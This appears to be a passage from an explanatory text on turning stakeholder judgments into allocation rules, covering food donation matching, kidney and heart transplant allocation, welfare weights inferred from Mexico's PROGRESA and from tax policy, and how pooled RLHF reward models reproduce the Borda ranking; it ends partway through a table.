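In one of the same harvesting studies, Weidinger and colleagues tested the effect of wording by replacing the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the outcomes. The veil no longer had a statistically significant effect. With 235 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the first study had found a large one with about as many participants. One of the original labels mentioned disadvantaged players, while the other mentioned only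 trees. Some participants may have been responding to that difference as much as to the harvests.

### From a scenario to a deployed system

If most of a hospital's stakeholders choose (51, 51, 51) over (101, 101, 1) after seeing both clearly, a scheduling system that always maximises the sum will sometimes make decisions they dislike. The hospital would then have reason to ask about minimum standards before it fits an exponent.

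A developer relying on these results would not know which rule any particular stakeholder holds. Each of Moore and colleagues' participants saw only four scenarios, each in a different context. A result of 75 per cent for the Nash proposal could mean that three-quarters of people always choose it, or that everyone chooses it three times out of four. The difference matters to a developer because in the first case a quarter of the stakeholders hold another rule, while in the second they all share the same tendency but apply it inconsistently.

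People can also endorse a choice without endorsing the formula that predicts it. Moore and colleagues do not assume that people multiply numbers in their heads. Someone who prefers the even split might still object to a system that multiplies utilities after learning that one person's near-zero utility can outweigh large gains for everyone else, or that the result depends on where the designer puts zero. The scenarios also state each benefit exactly and describe one decision, while a deployed system works from estimates and makes repeated decisions. As the weekly roster example showed, a rule that looks fair each week can leave everyone worse off over a year.

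Weidinger and colleagues came closest to testing endorsement, because they asked people to choose again after seeing their principle's effects and learning that it would now disadvantage them. That second choice was hypothetical, and the bonus at stake was at most £1.50. Studies of kidney allocation have run a more basic test, asking people the same question again on another day. A hospital choosing a rule for its scheduling system could show nurses a full year of rosters under each rule, including the weeks when their preferred rule gives them the worst shifts, and let them change their minds before it adopts one.

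## Projects that asked stakeholders how to allocate food, kidneys and hearts

Researchers have also asked people about existing allocation problems: which organisation should receive surplus food, which patients should receive a kidney, and how a country should distribute donated hearts. In each case they turned the answers into a scoring formula and built an allocation algorithm around it. The people they asked disagreed, so each algorithm needed an aggregation rule, which the researchers chose.

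### Food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes on food that shops and caterers would otherwise waste. When a donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, dispatchers handled more than 100 donations each. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations ended up with 70 per cent of the donations. Always picking the nearest recipient would shorten volunteers' journeys, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods would tend to get less.

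Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year designing an allocation algorithm with the people involved. They began with 23 participants: the three staff who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen completed every individual session. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance from the donor, the local poverty rate and the time since the last donation. The features came from earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders. Lee and colleagues left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have revealed the clients' race, gender or age.

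From each participant's answers they estimated a weight for every feature. Participant i's model then scores a recipient with features x₁, x₂ and so on as

uᵢ(x) = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + …

where the βs are that participant's weights. Participants could also write a scoring rule themselves, and later picked whichever model they thought represented them better. Lee and colleagues found that the way people build a model may influence the beliefs it records, so offering both methods was a useful check. Pardeshi and colleagues later used utilities from this project to test their learning algorithm.

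When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings by giving recipients more points for higher places. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because it is simple and works well even when the rankings are noisy estimates of what people think.

The Borda rule uses only the order of the models' scores, so the researchers never had to compare one person's units with another's, but the rule also ignores how much people care. Suppose there are only two recipients, and a volunteer's model scores the nearby one at 5.1 and the distant one at 5.0, while a food pantry manager's model scores them at 1 and 9. Each recipient gets one point and they tie, even if the volunteer barely minds which is chosen. A long list of recipients reduces the problem, because a recipient that someone strongly prefers will usually rank many places above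 the alternative.

The outcome also depends on each group's share of the vote. If each of the 15 people who completed the sessions had one vote, recipient organisations and volunteers would each have a third of the votes, staff 20 per cent and donors 13 per cent. Weighting the four groups equally would nearly double the donors' share. These shares work like welfare weights, and with one vote per person they would depend on who had time to take part.

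Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with human dispatchers on historical data. The algorithm allocated more donations to recipients with greater need without increasing the distance donations travelled. Participants also trusted the algorithm and considered it fair. However, a test on past donations shows only what the algorithm would have recommended, and dispatchers, who make the final decision, might not follow its advice. The system shows them each recommended recipient's Borda score and average rank within each stakeholder group, so they can see when volunteers and recipient organisations disagree about a recommendation.

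The clients who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know how the food reaches them, and that, for privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at recipient organisations represented them instead. A pantry manager may know clients' needs well, but also has an interest in the pantry's own supply.

### Kidney exchanges

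Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give one but isn't a medical match. A kidney exchange arranges swaps, so that each donor gives to another donor's patient. Sometimes several sets of swaps produce the same maximum number of transplants, and the exchange's algorithm has to choose one. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to break these ties using public judgments.

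They first asked 100 workers on Mechanical Turk which attributes of patients an allocation policy should and should not consider. The most popular were age (although the instructions had mentioned it as an example), health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 workers then compared patients who differed in these three respects. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each worker judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting profiles.

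Freedman and colleagues pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one patient over another equals the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. They also tried evenly spaced weights that kept the patients in the same order.

| Patient | Bradley-Terry score | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinking, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
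| 30, rare drinking, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, heavy drinking, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rare drinking, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, heavy drinking, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rare drinking, cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, heavy drinking, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, heavy drinking, cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

If an exchange maximised the total Bradley-Terry score, one patient with the top profile would outweigh one patient from each of the other seven profiles combined, because those seven scores add up to only 0.48. With the evenly spaced weights, any two patients would outweigh one. The Bradley-Terry scores are so far apart because they measure how reliably respondents chose one patient over another. If nearly everyone agreed that one patient had a slightly better claim, the model would give that patient a much higher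 score. No respondent compared one patient with two, so the answers cannot show how many transplants a better profile is worth.

Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that reach this number. The researchers chose to put the number of transplants ahead of every other consideration without asking the respondents to judge that rule.

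In five-year simulations, the algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom profile. The evenly spaced weights gave almost the same results, so the order of the profiles mattered far more than the gaps between their scores.

The weights mostly affected patients who were already hard to match because they had blood type O or their donor had type AB. Other patients' chances barely changed. A respondent who preferred the 30-year-old to the 70-year-old was therefore, in practice, mostly choosing between patients in these hard-to-match pairs. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange, which they think should consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

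### Asking the same person again

People usually answer each question only once in surveys like this one, so researchers can't tell whether their views are stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to compare kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

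When one patient had a clearly stronger claim, people gave the same answer at least 99 per cent of the time. Their answers were less stable in harder cases. In one, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while patient B would gain 20 years and had one. But B had waited seven years, compared with five for A, and would be able to work more hours after the transplant. About 63 per cent of answers favoured A, and people departed from their own more frequent choice 14 per cent of the time on average. The paper's abstract gives this rate as about 10 to 18 per cent for controversial cases, though its reported averages for individual cases range from 10 to 14 per cent.

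These figures understate how often two answers conflict. If someone randomly departs from their usual choice 14 per cent of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ about 24 per cent of the time.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people answered inconsistently. In the larger study, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and their choices varied more when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar claims. This fits the logistic model of error, in which people make more mistakes when the options are nearly equal.

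Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models picked the same patient. In the larger study, using the simpler of two fitting methods, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 83 per cent of comparisons. Models of two different people agreed almost as often, on 78 per cent. Much of the apparent instability comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even simulated answers from a perfectly consistent rule produced only 89 per cent agreement between sessions.

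A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average they departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. The highest rate is more than half the 34 to 38 per cent expected from someone who tossed a coin for every answer. The coin-toss rate is below 50 per cent because whichever patient came up more often would count as the usual answer.

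Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied without any clear direction. When a developer pools many people's answers, random errors partly cancel, but a shared drift towards simpler rules does not. Models' error rates in predicting answers were 5 to 16 per cent higher for participants with unstable preferences, and for these participants the errors grew over time.

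Deciding which answers a system should follow is harder. A person who stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided that it is irrelevant, or may just be tired after 200 comparisons. A developer can't tell which from the choices alone. They could show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, although this gives extra influence to what people think on the last day.

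### Hearts and the results of a whole system

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare the results of two national allocation policies, rather than choose which patient should receive a heart. In one question, option B offered 0.7 more years of life per donated heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but also 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing and 55 fewer transplants for patients from poor communities. Participants could choose A, choose B or answer that it was too close to call.

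Each policy has six results, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and reversed where lower is better. They assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The assumption makes the task feasible. Without some such structure, they prove, the number of comparisons needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

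Their algorithm searches for the weights in two phases. The first uses each answer to cut away the weights that contradict it. Suppose there were only two objectives, life years with weight w and waiting-list survival with weight 1 − w, and that option A was 0.3 better on life years and option B was 0.2 better on survival. If someone picks A, then 0.3w must be greater than 0.2(1 − w), so w is above 0.4. The algorithm chooses each question so that the cut passes near the centre of the remaining weights. This narrows the range quickly, but the search can stall before reaching the required precision, and the number of questions it will need can't be known in advance.

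The first phase ends after at most 30 questions, and the second begins if the weights are still too uncertain. It uses millions of hypothetical outcomes, each scaled so that the squares of its six values add up to 1. A person's favourite among these outcomes has values in the same proportions as the person's weights, so finding the favourite also finds the weights.

The algorithm asks questions to sort a random sample of the outcomes from best to worst. It then discards every outcome that this order and the earlier answers show to be no better than the current favourite, within a small error. It repeats this until few enough outcomes remain to compare directly. In simulations, the second phase could need more than 100 questions when used alone. Starting from the first phase's answers makes it much shorter and keeps its guarantee, which assumes that people answer without mistakes. When the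 simulated answers contained errors, the combined method produced 30 per cent less error than a rival that needed similarly few questions.

The researchers sent the survey to members of academic communities, and 26 people completed it, 14 of whom had doctorates. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 people quit after about eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. The results therefore come from just over half of those who started, and these people were probably the most comfortable with tables of percentages.

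Zilberstein and colleagues then asked each participant ten more random questions to test the fitted weights. The weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent when the researchers left out answers of "too close to call". Some of the wrong predictions may have occurred because participants answered inconsistently, as people did in the kidney studies, and some because a weighted sum can't represent their preferences. Asking new questions alone can't distinguish these causes, but repeating a few of the old ones would help.

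As another check, they gave language models the answers and explanations of the 13 participants who had explained their choices in writing. The best language model correctly predicted 79.2 per cent of those participants' answers, against 82.3 per cent for the weighted sum, a difference of four answers out of 130. This suggests that the weighted sum is adequate, but this check could easily miss a minority who think in terms of minimum standards.

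### What the optimised policy achieved

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting objective. They trained it on American data from January to March 2019, then simulated April to December using real records of donors and patients. For comparison, they calculated a hindsight optimum, the best a planner could have done knowing in advance which hearts and patients would arrive.

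| Objective | Range | Mean weight | Current policy | Optimised policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year of listing | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
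| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0 to 1,000 | 0.04 | 610 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | | | 0.308 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The optimised policy achieved 95% of the hindsight optimum's utility, compared with 66% for the current policy. It did better on every objective except distance, which rose by about a fifth. Participants gave distance little weight, although longer journeys carry some medical risk because a donated heart survives outside the body for less than four hours.

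The comparison favours the optimised policy because it scores both policies by the elicited utility, which the optimised policy was trained to maximise and the designers of the current rules never aimed at. A ratio of 0.95 shows that the optimisation worked, but it cannot show that the six objectives capture what matters or that 26 academics weigh them as patients would. Showing both sets of results to a new group of stakeholders would better test whether people prefer the new policy.

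The ratios also depend on an arbitrary zero. If the scale for life years started at 0 instead of 5, with the same value for each extra year, every policy's utility would rise by about 0.11 and the current policy's ratio would go from 0.66 to about 0.73. Differences between scores do not depend on the zero. Measured that way, the optimised policy closed about 84 per cent of the gap between the current policy and the hindsight optimum. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years closed about 77 per cent.

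About nine-tenths of the optimised policy's improvement comes from life years, which are estimated with statistical models of survival. Waiting-list survival has the second-largest weight but contributes almost nothing, because it was nearly the same under every policy. The weight stakeholders give an objective has little influence when no available policy can change that objective.

### Questions about decisions and questions about outcomes

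The food and kidney projects asked about individual decisions. American transplant officials have used a similar method to help set the weights in the weighted score now used to rank lung patients. They invited the public to say which of two attributes, such as blood type or distance, should matter more. Heart allocation may move to the same system.

Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone may favour a younger patient only because younger patients usually gain more years. If the algorithm already has a good estimate of the years each patient would gain, adding a separate weight for age counts the same reason twice. People also can't be expected to foresee how a weight will affect thousands of transplants. The kidney respondents had no way to know that their answers would mainly affect patients with particular blood types. Preferences about outcomes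 also stay usable when medicine changes, since a new treatment may change which patients gain most without changing how much people value a year of life.

Questions about outcomes do not show which methods people will accept. The optimised heart policy uses a neural network with 11 inputs to help rank patients, but the survey did not ask whether those inputs were fair grounds for choosing between people. Freedman and colleagues began by asking about this, and report that most respondents did not consider race an acceptable ground. Someone must also decide which outcomes to list. In the heart study, the researchers did this with clinical experts, so participants who cared about, say, children or rural patients could not say so.

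A developer could combine the two by first asking stakeholders which facts about a person the system may use, then having them compare the results of policies that stay within those limits. For example, the hospital's nurses might rule out seniority as a ground for better shifts before comparing full years of rosters.

### Who chose how to combine the answers

| Project | Who answered | What they compared | Aggregation rule, as chosen by the researchers | Evidence of effects |
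|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | staff, recipient organisations, volunteers, donors | possible recipients of a donation | Borda rule over individual models | test on past donations |
| Kidneys | online workers | pairs of patients | one Bradley-Terry model for all answers, used only for ties | simulation |
| Hearts | members of academic communities | results of two policies | average of individual weights | simulation |

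The food project came closest to consulting people about the aggregation rule. Lee and colleagues explained to participants how the models' rankings would be combined, showed them the results, and interviewed them about both. But participants who find a rule acceptable after seeing it might still prefer another. In the kidney study, respondents' disagreements simply became part of the pooled scores. Zilberstein and colleagues call the average of people's weights "just one of many possible aggregation strategies", and suggest alternatives that account for fairness or discourage strategic answers.

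The heart study arguably did ask about distribution, since two of its six objectives concern disadvantaged patients. Participants who gave these objectives a high weight were saying how much a transplant for someone from a poor community should count, which is part of what a welfare function specifies. Each participant's "utility" is therefore closer to a small welfare function for patients than to a measure of the participant's own welfare. The food models are similar, because a volunteer whose model favours areas with high poverty has already put a view about fairness into it.

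The heart study therefore aggregates twice. Participants' weights partly determine how to trade one group of patients against another, and the average across participants determines how to trade one participant's view against another's. Participants had a say only in the first step, and the objectives limited what they could express there. For example, average life years are the same whether two patients gain 19 years and 1 year or 10 years each, so a participant who wanted to give priority to the patient with less to gain could do so only indirectly, through the other objectives.

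If developers then applied an egalitarian rule to the 26 utilities, they would protect the participant whose opinions the chosen policy satisfied least. That participant could care only about distance, in which case the rule might do nothing for the worst-off patients.

Averaging the participants' weights is equivalent to adding up their utilities, so it needs a common unit. The researchers created one by scaling each participant's weights to the same overall size, but the result can depend on how size is measured. Suppose Ana cares only about life years, while Ben cares equally about life years and the transplant rate for poor communities. If each person's weights add up to 1, Ana has (1, 0) and Ben has (0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.75, 0.25), so life years count three times as much as the transplant rate. If instead the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, Ana still has (1, 0)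 but Ben has (0.71, 0.71). The average is then (0.85, 0.35), and life years count 2.4 times as much.

Suppose one policy improves life years by 10 per cent of their range, and another improves the transplant rate by 27 per cent of its range. The first scale favours the life-years policy, and the second favours the transplant-rate policy. Both scales represent Ana's and Ben's individual preferences perfectly, and the heart study's algorithm uses both at different stages.

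The ranges matter for the same reason. The designers could halve the range for life years and adjust Ben's weights so that he still ranked every policy as before. Measured in the original units, the average on the first scale would then count life years four times as much as the transplant rate instead of three times, even though neither person had changed their mind.

Neither scale measures whether heart allocation matters more to Ana or to Ben. Equal total weights for both can still be defended as an equal say for each participant. But this is a judgment about fairness between participants, and the 26 may well have had opinions about it too.

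## Welfare weights inferred from public programmes

Governments have made millions of allocation decisions with real money, and economists can work backwards from them instead of asking people new questions. They assume that a past policy was the best one available under some welfare function, estimate how much each person gained from it, and solve for the welfare weights that would make it the best.

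### Working backwards from a choice

Suppose a town can afford one more cash grant. A farming household would gain 10 points of well-being from it, and a shopkeeping household would gain 6. Both grants cost the same, and the officials are indifferent between them. If F is the weight they give the farming household and S the weight they give the shopkeeping one, then

F × 10 = S × 6

so F is 0.6 of S. The town may already have given grants to 70 farming households and only 30 shopkeeping ones, which makes the officials look as if they favour farmers. But officials who weighted everyone equally would have given the last grant to the farmers without hesitation.

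The calculation should use the gains of the next households in line, which can differ from the average. If the farming households that already have grants gained 15 each, using that figure would make F 0.4 times S instead of 0.6 times.

Officials rarely reveal exact indifference, but many rank applicants, and each pair in a ranking can be treated as a pairwise comparison. If officials rank a farming household that would gain 10 above a shopkeeping household that would gain 6, the weight on farmers, F, must be more than 0.6 of the weight on shopkeepers, S. If they also rank a shopkeeping household that would gain 8 above the same farming household, F must be less than 0.8 of S. The officials therefore give farmers less weight than shopkeepers, even though they rank the farming household first in one of the two pairs.

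### Mexico's PROGRESA programme

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, applied this reasoning to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that Mexico launched in 1997. The programme paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they attended medical check-ups or sent their children to school. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as income, housing materials and indigenous language.

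The programme suits the method because its administrators chose at random which villages would join first. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in 1998 and the other 186 in 2000, so researchers can compare the two groups to measure the payments' effects. Among eligible households, consumption rose by about 16 per cent and young children had fewer sick days, but school attendance barely changed. Björkegren and colleagues used data from 6,784 eligible households to estimate how these effects varied with household characteristics, then predicted the gains for all 7,767 households in their ranking. Consumption rose more in Indigenous households than in others.

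They modelled the value of paying a household as

value = w × (1 + b₁ × change in consumption + b₂ × change in sick days + b₃ × change in missed school days)

where w is the household's welfare weight and the 1 stands for the value of making the payment whatever its effects. Consumption enters as a logarithm, so equal percentage gains count equally. The model treats the ranking as a series of picks, in which households with a higher value are more likely to come next. A computer then finds the weights that make the observed order most probable.

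The ranking alone can't separate w from the weights on outcomes, b₁ to b₃, because either could put a household high in the ranking. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assumed that some characteristics, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 and of men aged 55 or over, affect what a household gains but not its w. Two households may have the same income, size and indigenous status, and therefore the same w, but differ in their predicted gains because their members differ in age and sex. The ranking of such households reveals the weights on outcomes. Once those are known, the ranking of households with similar total gains but different incomes, for example, reveals the weights on people.

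This assumption may not hold, because the poverty score itself took household structure into account. A household with several older men could have ranked high because officials thought it needy, regardless of how much it stood to gain. Björkegren and colleagues warn that the method can give wrong results when an excluded characteristic signals need.

### The result for indigenous households

The table shows their estimates converted from a logarithmic scale. Each figure is a household's weight relative to that of an otherwise identical household, so 1 means equal treatment. The figures in the first column do not account for differences in benefit. The last column gives the median answers from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

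| Household | Original ranking, ignoring benefits | Original score, allowing for benefits | 2003 score, allowing for benefits | Residents' stated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| one more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| head completed middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Indigenous households ranked much higher than similar households, but their larger gains more than explain the difference. After accounting for those gains, the original ranking implies that indigenous households received about 0.84 times the weight of other households (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96). If the officials had weighted all households equally and kept the same weights on outcomes, indigenous households' advantage in the ranking would have been 1.99 on the study's logarithmic scale, instead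 of 0.61.

It is safer to conclude that the programme did not favour indigenous households than that it disfavoured them. The weight on these households rises above 1 when Björkegren and colleagues measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, when they use only the list of who was eligible, and in most versions where they fix the weights on outcomes in advance. In these versions, however, indigenous households usually get less extra weight than the ranking alone suggests.

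As with the ward manager Omar's answers, the inferred weights depend on the scale used to measure gains. On the logarithmic scale, an extra 10 pesos is a larger gain for a poorer household, so a smaller difference in welfare weights is enough to explain its high rank. If gains are measured in pesos, they are equal, and only a higher weight can explain any priority for the poorer household.

The estimates attribute about 45 per cent of the programme's value to its effect on consumption. This suggests that officials valued consumption more than the families did. Families choose how to use the money, and officials who were content with those choices would value the payment itself and give no further weight to its effects. In *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight suggest that officials may have worried that parents were spending too little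 on their children. Effects on health and schooling account for less than 1 per cent of the estimated value, although policy documents emphasised both.

The researchers describe residents' values as broadly similar to those implied by the programme. Most weights do have the same direction, but their sizes often differ. Residents gave households with an educated head almost the same weight as other households, while the original score implies about half as much. They also cared more about children's health than the score implies. Residents answered the survey more than two decades after the programme began, so their answers can't show whether the programme matched public opinion at the time.

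### Weights implied by tax schedules

Economists have applied the inverse approach to taxes for longer. The principle is that under the best tax system, the cost of giving a group one euro equals the group's weighted benefit (Isaak and Jessen, 2023, *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*). Giving a group one euro can cost the government more or less than one euro, because people change how much they earn when taxes change.

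*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) uses all American income tax returns for 2012 to estimate what it costs the government to give $1 to people at different incomes. Giving low earners $1 through a larger tax credit costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to receive more of the credit. Giving high earners $1 through lower tax rates costs only about $0.65, because the lower rates lead them to earn more, and they pay tax on the extra earnings. If the tax schedule is the best available, a dollar for the lowest earners must be worth 1.15/0.65, or about 1.77 times as much as a dollar for the highest earners. If it were worth less than that, the government could increase welfare by shifting money to high earners, and if it were worth more, by shifting money to low earners.

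That ratio does not determine the exponent p. A utilitarian who gave poor people 1.77 times the weight of rich people would produce it. If the rich consumed ten times as much as the poor, so would someone who weighted everyone equally and used a power mean of consumption with p at about 0.75. The two would disagree once the consumption gap changed. If the rich consumed only twice as much, the first person would still value a poor person's dollar at 1.77 times a rich person's, but the second would value it at about 1.19 times.

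Hendren's main use for the weights does not depend on whether the tax schedule is fair. Suppose a policy would give poor people $1 and cost rich people $1.50. The government could adopt it, take the dollar back from the poor through the tax system and use the savings to give the rich about $1.77. The poor would be no worse off and the rich would be 27 cents better off, so the gains could be divided to benefit both. This calculation uses 1.77 as a measure of the cost of redistribution, which nobody has to endorse as a moral judgment.

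### What a past decision cannot reveal

The inverse approach assumes that the decision maker's values explain whatever part of a choice the measured benefits and costs do not. But the town officials' indifference between the two households could have several other explanations.

| Why the officials were indifferent | Their actual weight on farmers, relative to shopkeepers |
|---|---|
| they forecast gains of 10 and 6, at equal cost | 0.6 |
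| they wrongly forecast a gain of 8 for each | 1 |
| a grant to farmers costs twice as much | 1.2 |
| the law requires them to treat both groups alike | unknown |
| they need the shopkeepers' votes | unknown |

Mexican officials could easily have misjudged the programme's effects. They designed the original score to identify poor households, and they chose the first recipients before the later surveys made it possible to estimate those effects. They may have given indigenous households equal or greater weight without knowing how much more those households would gain. Björkegren and colleagues accept that policymakers' beliefs could differ from the measured effects, and recommend the method as a way to correct a policy's course. To recover what officials valued at the time, researchers would also need a record of the effects those officials expected.

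Costs matter less here, because almost every household in the sample qualified for a similar transfer. But families who received payments shared some of the money with neighbours, and the experiment can't show whether some kinds of household shared more than others. Officials may also have seen needs that the data omit. If they favoured one ethnic group and the researcher left ethnicity out of the welfare weights, the bias could look like a preference for a particular income level.

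Political pressure is easier to see in tax policy. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, inferred welfare weights from the detailed tax plans that four parties submitted to an independent government bureau before the 2002 election. All four plans implied more weight for middle earners than for the working poor, although the parties ranged from socialists to conservative liberals and their rhetoric differed sharply. Three of the plans differed from the existing system by only 2 to 5 per cent on the researchers' measure, while the socialists' plan differed by 14 per cent. Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, found that the weights implied by Swedish tax policy from 1971 to 2012 were also higher around middle incomes.

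Few people would defend a principle that values an extra euro more for a middle earner than for a poor worker. Jacobs and colleagues think the parties were probably competing for the many middle-income voters, and avoiding large changes because they would have to form coalitions after the election. They therefore call their estimates political weights instead of welfare weights. They also consider moral explanations. For example, a belief that work gives people dignity could justify lower taxes on low-paid workers and make the poor seem to count for less than they do.

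The Dutch estimates for top earners are slightly negative, which would mean that making rich people better off counts as a loss. Top tax rates were a little above the level that raises the most revenue, so a cut would have helped both the rich and the treasury. Parties might have chosen such rates out of hostility to high incomes, or they might have misjudged how people respond to taxes. The negative weights disappear if people respond half as strongly as assumed. A negative weight is a sign that something may be wrong, but a mistaken forecast can also produce a weight of 0.6, which would raise no suspicion.

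### Copying officials or correcting them

A developer might still prefer an official's past decisions to a survey. Officials choose under real budgets and face the consequences, while survey respondents can favour a group without giving anything up. Officials' decisions also settle disagreements that a developer would otherwise have to settle by choosing an aggregation rule. And in a democracy, voters can remove officials whose priorities they reject. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* argues that giving disadvantaged groups extra weight for reasons of fairness is a moral judgment that should be left to democratically accountable decision makers rather than the analysts who calculate costs and benefits.

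But that argument implies that officials have authority over future decisions as well as past ones. A system that infers weights from old records and applies them indefinitely takes those future decisions away from them. Officials also change their minds, as Mexico's did when they revised the poverty score in 2003 and the implied weight on indigenous households rose from 0.84 to 1.06.

Copying can also preserve a mistake after better information has exposed it. Suppose the town's officials valued everyone equally but wrongly expected both households to gain 8. A system that infers a weight of 0.6 for farmers, then learns that the farmers would gain 10 and the other household 6, will still be indifferent between them because the weight includes the officials' forecasting error. Given the same information, the officials would choose the farmers. If a developer then used that weight to allocate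 medical care, the system would discriminate against farmers who need treatment because officials had misjudged the gains from cash grants.

In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl tried to infer a moral standard from American taxes between 1979 and 2010. They concluded that the results either undermine the approach as a source of moral guidance or challenge assumptions that economists routinely make when evaluating welfare. The public may also disagree with the weights its government's policies imply. *Who Should Get Money?* (2024) reports that Americans' stated welfare weights favour the poor more strongly than the country's taxes and transfers do.

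Björkegren and colleagues propose using the inferred weights for a "value audit", in which policymakers or civil society groups compare them with the values people say they hold and redesign the policy where the two differ. An audit needs much weaker assumptions than copying the weights, because nobody has to believe that the old policy was the best available. The town's officials could look at the 0.6 and say whether they intended it. If they say they expected both households to gain 8, the developer should keep their equal weights and replace their forecasts, and the next grant should go to the farmers.

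## The aggregation rule applied when human feedback is pooled

Most developers of language models fit a reward model to pooled comparisons, rather than asking people for a welfare function or inferring one from past decisions. When annotators disagree, the fitting method determines how the reward model ranks the responses. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, this ranking is the one given by the Borda rule.

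### From the training loss to the Borda rule

Take a single prompt, such as a request for feedback on a poem, and a set of possible responses. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z, and r(y) the score that the reward model gives y. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this share as σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a gap between scores into a probability. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable, which means minimising the loss

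L = −(average over pairs y, z of P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)))

At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. Raising r(y) a little makes the model more confident that y wins every comparison it appears in. That improves the fit where annotators chose y and worsens it where they rejected y. The two effects cancel when

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)] = 0

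or, after moving P to the other side,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative. The left-hand side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y. Fitting the model therefore makes every response's predicted win rate equal its actual one. The predicted win rate depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

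Ernst Zermelo published the matching condition in a 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the ranking result for RLHF.

Suppose the model can give blunt, balanced or rambling feedback on the poem. Sixty per cent of the annotators rank the responses blunt, balanced, rambling, and the other 40 per cent rank them balanced, rambling, blunt.

| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Reward model's prediction |
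|---|---|---|
| blunt beats balanced | 60% | 42% |
| blunt beats rambling | 60% | 78% |
| balanced beats rambling | 100% | 82% |

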